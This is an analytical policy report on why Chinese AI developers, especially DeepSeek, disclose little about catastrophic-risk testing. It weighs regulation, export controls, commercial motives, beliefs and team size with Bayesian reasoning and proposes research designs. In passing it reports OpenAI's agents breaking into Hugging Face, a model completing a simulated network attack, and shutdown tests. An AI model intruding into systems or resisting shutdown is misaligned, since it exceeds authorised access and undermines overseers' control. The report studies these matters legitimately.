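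Z.ai's August delay can't have been a response to a framework published in September unless the company knew what was coming. It might have known, because it helped write earlier TC260 standards, but it also had other reasons to delay. British and American testers had just shown that Kimi K3 could complete a simulated attack on a company network, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. DeepSeek's policy came out eight days after the Concordia findings, which is too little time for a company to write 12 pages and staff a committee in response. But DeepSeek had commissioned the findings and may have seen a draft.

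In 2025, DeepSeek released V3.2 with no safety results 77 days after Framework 2.0. It published its policy 80 days after Framework 3.0. Both frameworks were guidance and both covered loss of control, so guidance alone was evidently not enough. Something else must have differed between the two autumns, either the strength of the official message or the other four influences. Official concern could still explain the change, since TC260's warning was more specific the second time and Xi had just spoken.

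### Where the wording came from

The details of DeepSeek's policy are better evidence than its date, and some of them resemble EU rules. The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026), DeepSeek describes its subject as systemic risk from the "high-impact dual-use capabilities" of its own models. The policy and the EU's code of practice cover nearly the same four areas, including harmful manipulation, which many developers leave out. The code, in the version published as *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), begins with a principle of managing risk throughout a model's life, and DeepSeek adopts the same aim. Signatories of the code publish a summary of their framework, and DeepSeek called its document a summary.

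The timing is also consistent with this explanation. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. That would have given a Chinese company offering a large model in Europe a legal reason to prepare a document like this one, and its business customers there a reason to ask for it.

The match with the EU code is only partial, because the code also covers radiological and nuclear weapons, which DeepSeek doesn't mention. DeepSeek didn't copy TC260's list either, since that list includes nuclear weapons and missiles.

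Other details of DeepSeek's policy seem to come from Chinese sources. China's 2023 rules on ethics review in science and technology call for committees of at least seven members with one chair, and DeepSeek's committee fits that description. The rules also call for some outside members, whereas DeepSeek invites outsiders only when it needs them. According to ChinaTechNews, the policy refers to red-line categories from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory. So DeepSeek used work by Chinese safety researchers who had been publishing on these risks for more than a year while company reports left them out.

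The levels and the filter-free tests reflect DeepSeek's own situation. A company far behind the frontier would hardly need a level for models that match it, and testing without the service's filters matters mainly to a company that publishes weights. DeepSeek also answers critics of open-weight releases. It writes that the question is rarely whether to release a model, and usually through which channel and under what conditions. It adds that defenders benefit from models they can run themselves. A company that was only obeying officials would have had less need to defend open weights at such length, although Xi's support for open source made this a safe position.

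The policy shows no visible sign of investor influence. DeepSeek was raising money in 2026, and an investor might well have asked about the risk of a ban or a lawsuit, but nothing in the policy is specific to that concern.

The wording therefore points somewhat more to the influence of European law and Chinese safety researchers than to that of Framework 3.0. But where DeepSeek found its template may have little to do with why it wanted one. If officials had told it to do something about frontier risk, it could easily have started from a European document, because Europe had already written down what such a document should contain.

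### A policy without results

DeepSeek's policy does not raise SemiAnalysis's 3.6% figure, because the policy describes how the company will decide about future models and gives no results for existing ones. Meta and Cohere showed that a company can have a frontier safety policy and still report little about a particular model.

The shutdown results for V4-Pro-0813 are closer to what was missing, but Concordia published them, so repeating SemiAnalysis's search of developers' own documents might not find them.

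The policy applies only to DeepSeek. The day after its release, Alibaba published the weights of a new Qwen4 model and MiniMax launched its M4 flagship, according to headlines on TechNode.

DeepSeek did make one promise that outsiders can check, which is to publish a model card with every general-purpose model and a technical report where appropriate. ChinaTechNews reports that each card must state the risks DeepSeek evaluated and its reasons for releasing the model. V4's card included neither, so even a short statement would be an improvement. But DeepSeek could keep the promise by writing only that it had assessed a model in all four areas and found it to be L1 in each. Readers would then know that tests had taken place, which no DeepSeek report has disclosed for these risks, but they still wouldn't see the results.

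## What evidence would tell the explanations apart?

DeepSeek's promised model cards may show that the company now tests for catastrophic risk, but not why it published nothing on the subject before. Chinese regulation, US export controls, commercial interest, beliefs about risk and small safety teams could each have led to the same omission from V4's report, so only evidence that some of these explanations predict and others don't can tell them apart.

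Intelligence analysts have a method for choosing between rival explanations, which the US National Academies call perhaps the best known of its kind. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Richards Heuer asks analysts to list the possible explanations, compare each with the evidence in a matrix, and work out which evidence separates them. A fact that fits every explanation equally well doesn't help them choose, however striking it is.

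The explanations also have to exclude each other, but all five could be partly true. *Understanding Bayesianism* (Bennett, Charman and Fairfield, 2021) solves this problem by rewording each explanation as a claim about the main cause. For example, greed and grievance can both contribute to a rebellion, but they can't both be its main cause. The table therefore treats each explanation as a possible main reason why Chinese developers say little about catastrophic risk. "Nothing" in the table means that the explanation makes no prediction.

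| Main cause | Do unpublished weapons or hacking tests exist? | Do Chinese and English documents differ? | Do companies on the Entity List publish less? | Do hosted-only models get fuller reports than downloadable ones? | Does disclosure grow with safety staff? | Does disclosure jump when the state requires tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Rarely, since no rule requires them | Yes, the regulator's categories appear mostly in Chinese | Nothing | Yes, but only on content | Nothing | Yes |
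| Export controls | Yes | Yes, with less about danger in English | No, they publish more because they have less to lose | No, silence hides more about a hosted model | Nothing | No, results stay private |
| Commercial interest | Nothing | Yes, each suits its own customers | Nothing | Yes, a host can advertise danger and control access | Nothing | Only for results that help sales |
| Beliefs about risk | No | No | Nothing | No | Yes, worried companies hire more testers | Only to the required minimum |
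| Small safety teams | Cheap ones at most | Nothing | Nothing | Slightly, because downloadable models need an extra test | Yes | Slowly, with cheap tests first |

The last column assumes a rule that requires companies to test but not to publish. If a law required publication, reports would change no matter which explanation was right.

The most useful thing to find out is whether unpublished tests exist, because the export-control explanation requires them and the belief explanation predicts hardly any. The number of safety staff is less useful. If companies with more testers publish more, the testers may be the reason, or the companies may have hired them because their leaders already took the danger seriously.

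### One observation, worked through

Mistral also published little about catastrophic risk. Bayes' rule shows how far that should shift opinion about the Chinese companies. Each of the five explanations starts with a weight of 0.2. That weight is multiplied by the likelihood, which is how probable the observation would be if that explanation were the main cause. Dividing the result by the sum of all five products gives the new weight.

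| Main cause | Starting weight | Likelihood that Mistral publishes little | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Export controls | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Commercial interest | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Beliefs about risk | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Small safety teams | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.42 | 1.0 (before rounding) |

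The likelihoods are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Chinese content rules and US export controls get a low likelihood because, if either were the main cause in China, Mistral's silence would need a separate reason. Customers and a shortage of testers get a higher one because they could affect a company in Paris much as they affect one in Hangzhou. Developers' beliefs get a slightly lower likelihood than those two because developers in the two cities may not share them.

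If Mistral's silence were equally likely under all five explanations, their weights would not change. With a likelihood of 0.6 for each, every product is 0.12, the total is 0.60, and each weight stays at 0.2. The weights would also stay at 0.2 if the shared likelihood were 0.05, because even a surprising observation changes them only when its likelihood differs between explanations.

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, caution that such numbers are partly arbitrary and recommend trying several sets of starting weights. Starting with 0.5 for regulation and 0.125 for each of the others would give about 0.30 for regulation and 0.22 each for commercial interest and small teams. Regulation would still lead, but by much less.

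Fairfield and Charman also measure the strength of evidence in decibels, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between two likelihoods. Mistral's silence favours commercial interest over regulation by 0.6 to 0.2, or 4.8 decibels. It favours commercial interest over beliefs by only 0.8 decibels, and the smallest difference anyone can judge reliably is about 1. The order of the top three explanations in the table therefore means almost nothing. Fairfield and Charman suggest treating about 30 decibels, or odds of 1,000 to 1, as decisive. Reaching that would take seven independent observations of 4.8 decibels each.

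Independent observations are hard to find. Cohere also published only content tests with Command A. Multiplying by the same likelihoods again would cut the probabilities of the regulation and export-control explanations to about 0.04 each. But Cohere resembles Mistral in size and customers, so anyone who knows about Mistral should be less surprised by Cohere, and the second update should be smaller. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) concludes that public disclosures don't suggest that leading open-weight developers evaluate safety rigorously. This is more evidence that developers outside China also report little, but it partly overlaps with the evidence from Mistral and Cohere.

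A study can make an explanation more or less probable even if that explanation doesn't predict the result. Suppose a study tests whether companies on the Entity List publish less than, the same as or more than similar unlisted companies. Under the four explanations that make no prediction, each result can have a likelihood of one third. Under the export-control explanation, "more" might have a likelihood of 0.6, and "less" and "the same" 0.2 each, since a listed company could also keep quiet in the hope of getting off the list. If all five explanations start with an equal weight of 0.2, the export-control explanation would rise to 0.31 if listed companies published more and fall to 0.13 if they published less. Silence from listed companies therefore wouldn't prove that they fear the list.

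### Five studies

Each cell gives a result that would count against the explanation at the top of its column.

| Study | Regulation | Export controls | Commercial interest | Beliefs about risk | Small safety teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched comparison of companies and releases | Developers outside China focus on content just as much | Listed companies publish no more than similar unlisted ones | Companies with the same customers publish very different amounts | Companies whose leaders warn of catastrophe publish no more than others | Companies with bigger safety teams publish no more |
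| Parallel reading of Chinese and English documents | Chinese documents don't use the regulator's categories either | English documents cover danger as fully as Chinese ones | Documents for different customers cover the same risks | A company takes catastrophic risk seriously in one language only | Finished results appear in one language only |
| Dated comparison around a binding rule or Entity List entry | Reports stay the same after a rule requires weapons tests | A company's reports stay the same after it joins the list | Companies publish required results that do nothing for sales | Companies go well beyond the required tests | Full results appear within weeks of the rule |
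| Confidential interviews | Staff say that the rules didn't affect what they tested | Staff know of no withheld result | Staff say that sales never came up | Staff describe leaders who were worried | Staff say that testers were free to do the work |
| Access for auditors | Files contain weapons tests that no rule required | Files contain no unpublished weapons or hacking tests | Files contain flattering results that the company never used | Files contain repeated, costly tests for catastrophic risk | Files contain finished tests that only needed writing up |

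### Comparing companies and releases

A study could pair each Chinese release with a foreign one of similar ability, size, date and licence, and compare what the developers published. SemiAnalysis has already recorded the dates and licences of 857 Chinese releases, but the study would still need a list of foreign releases made by the same rules.

Researchers would also need a finer measure than whether a report contains any safety result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) offers one. Its researchers read the technical reports and model cards of popular open-weight models, including the ten most downloaded families of January to October 2025. They noted whether each developer reported any of five safeguards:

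- filtering dangerous material out of the training data
- training the model to resist tampering
- testing it after tampering
- releasing it in stages
- making copies traceable

Stability AI's video generator, Stable Video Diffusion, got "No Mention" on all five. The researchers treated models with shared documents as one family, which avoids the distortion from counting small variants as separate releases. To address the question here, they would need to add columns for weapons, hacking and loss of control.

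The best comparison may be between models from a single company. Alibaba publishes the weights of some Qwen models and keeps others on its own servers. Comparing their reports would hold the regulator, the leaders' beliefs and the size of the safety team roughly constant. But companies often keep their strongest models to themselves, and stronger models deserve more testing, so a fuller report for a hosted model might reflect its ability rather than the decision to withhold its weights.

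The main danger in any matched study is that companies which look alike may differ in ways nobody recorded. Research on the Entity List shows how much the choice of method and sample can matter. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, studied publicly traded Chinese manufacturers and found that being put on the list raised their research spending relative to their size. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched companies using data from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase. Both studies covered many companies, whereas a comparison based on Z.ai would have a sample of one.

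### Reading the Chinese and the English

Two readers could independently note every risk a company mentions in its Chinese announcements, user agreements and model cards, and in its English documents. They would need to work from the originals, because a translator who renders *anquan* as "safety" in one document and "security" in another can create a difference the company didn't intend or hide one it did.

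If a company's English documents discuss danger less than its Chinese ones, export controls would be only one possible reason. The company might write more in Chinese because officials read those documents, or shorten the English version because foreign customers want benchmark scores. The topics left out would help separate these explanations. If the English version drops political content but keeps the material on hacking, fear of the US government is a poor explanation.

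Finding no difference between the two versions would be harder to interpret, and this is the main way the study could mislead. American officials can read Chinese, so a company that seriously feared them would leave a weapons result out of both. Its two versions would then match, as one would also expect from a company that thinks the risk is trivial.

### Before and after a rule

A dated comparison measures how a company's reports change after an event, then subtracts the change at a similar company that the event didn't affect. Suppose a company covers two of ten risk topics before it is added to the Entity List and four afterwards, while an unlisted competitor goes from two to three. The estimated effect of the listing is then one extra topic.

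The most informative event would be a Chinese rule that requires dangerous-capability tests. None exists yet, but researchers could record what each company publishes now, so that they have a baseline if the rules change.

DeepSeek's place on the Entity List would be another event to study if the Commerce Department ever published it. But the planned listing was in the news by June 2026, and DeepSeek could have changed what it publishes at that point. A study that dated the event to the official notice would count any such change as part of the "before" period and underestimate the effect.

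Other causes may change at the same time, as they did in late 2026. Comparing two companies controls only for influences that affect both equally, and a stronger model, a new investor or an embarrassing outside test usually affects just one.

### Interviews and audits

A company's staff know whether it withheld any results. An interviewer should ask them about particular decisions, such as who decided what went into V4's report, which results existed at the time, and who wanted to leave something out. Asking generally why Chinese companies publish so little would mostly elicit opinions.

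The Future of Life Institute (2025) usefully asked companies whether a written policy requires them to notify outside authorities when a test shows unacceptable risk, even if they never release the model. Companies could answer that they notify only regulators. A Chinese company that gave this answer might have dangerous results that it reports to the state but not to the public. The survey also shows why staff numbers need follow-up questions, since one respondent listed a full-time staff of "One" for its product safety team, which is responsible for immediate matters such as preventing jailbreaks.

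People may give a flattering reason instead of the real one. Fairfield and Charman therefore recommend treating an interview as evidence that a source said something, not that it is true. Suppose an engineer says that the company withheld a hacking score because of the Entity List. The chance of hearing this might be 0.5 if export controls were the main cause, and still 0.2 if the team was too small, because blaming the US government is more comfortable than admitting that nobody ran the test. The ratio is 2.5, or about 4 decibels, so the remark is weaker evidence than Mistral's silence. Staff who agree to talk may also be unusually unhappy with their employer, and confidentiality makes their accounts hard for others to check.

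Auditors could check those accounts against test logs, computing records and drafts of the report. Without publishing the results or naming companies, they could report, for instance, that three of seven developers had tested their flagship model's ability to help with biological weapons before release. A company afraid of export controls would then have less reason to refuse an audit.

CAICT, an institute under the industry ministry, already tests models and is one possible auditor in China. ChinAI reports that CAICT planned to issue certificates and publicise results after its 2026 round. If a company received a certificate and left it out of its model documents, the omission would be a small clue about what the company thinks its readers value.

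Voluntary audits are most likely to mislead because of which companies volunteer. Companies with no damaging results in their files have the most to gain from an audit, so a series of reassuring audits could come from an unrepresentative group. Finding no records would also be ambiguous, because a company could have deleted a result or run the test outside its usual systems. Auditors would learn more if they chose the companies and requested the records before anyone knew which releases they would examine.

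### When two causes would each be enough

Even with perfect studies, it would be hard to rank causes that combine. The usual test for a cause is to ask whether the effect would have happened without it. This test fails when another cause would have produced the same effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes two assassins who aim at a dictator. One fires, and the other sees this and holds back. Her shot kills the dictator, but he would have died without it because the second assassin would have fired.

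Suppose a company would leave a weapons test out of its report if either no rule required the test or no customer wanted it. If the company could keep the result private, requiring the test would not change the report while customers stayed indifferent. Customer demand would not change it either without a rule. A study of either change alone would find no effect and might wrongly dismiss a real cause. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) shows that the same thing happens in epidemiology, where a true cause of a disease can look harmless because many patients would have become ill from something else.

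With five causes the problem can be severe. If each were enough to keep a company from publishing, and each applied independently to half of all companies, then removing regulation from the companies it affects would lead only one in 16 of them (½ × ½ × ½ × ½) to start publishing. At least one of the other four causes would still apply to the rest. The study would report an effect of about 6%, although regulation alone was enough to keep every company in the group from publishing.

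Causes that only work together create the opposite problem. If a company stays silent only when the rules are lax and its customers are indifferent, removing either cause ends the silence, so each seems to explain 100% of it. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, notes that the shares of a disease attributed to different causes one at a time usually add up to more than 100%. Likewise, if regulation explained 40% of Chinese developers' silence, the shares of the other explanations wouldn't necessarily add up to 60%.

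Bayes' rule can handle combinations if each one has its own weight. There are 31 ways to pick one or more of the five causes, and any two could substitute for each other, work together, or act as a major and a minor cause. Bennett and colleagues recommend starting with the simple explanations and adding complicated ones only if the evidence suggests they would do much better. Adding one later means starting over with new initial weights, because a new explanation has to take its weight from the others.

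Levine's solution is to ask what a specific intervention would change. Here, that means asking what companies would publish if Beijing required weapons tests, if large customers asked for the results, or if someone paid for ten more testers. Each question has an answer even when the causes overlap, and the answers don't have to sum to a particular total.

The order in which the causes act also matters. A company that never tests, because its team is small or its leaders see no danger, has no results to withhold out of fear of export controls. That fear could have had no effect so far and still become the main obstacle to publishing once companies start testing. A Chinese rule that required companies to test their models for weapons risks might therefore produce more results and also give companies their first reason to hide results from Washington.
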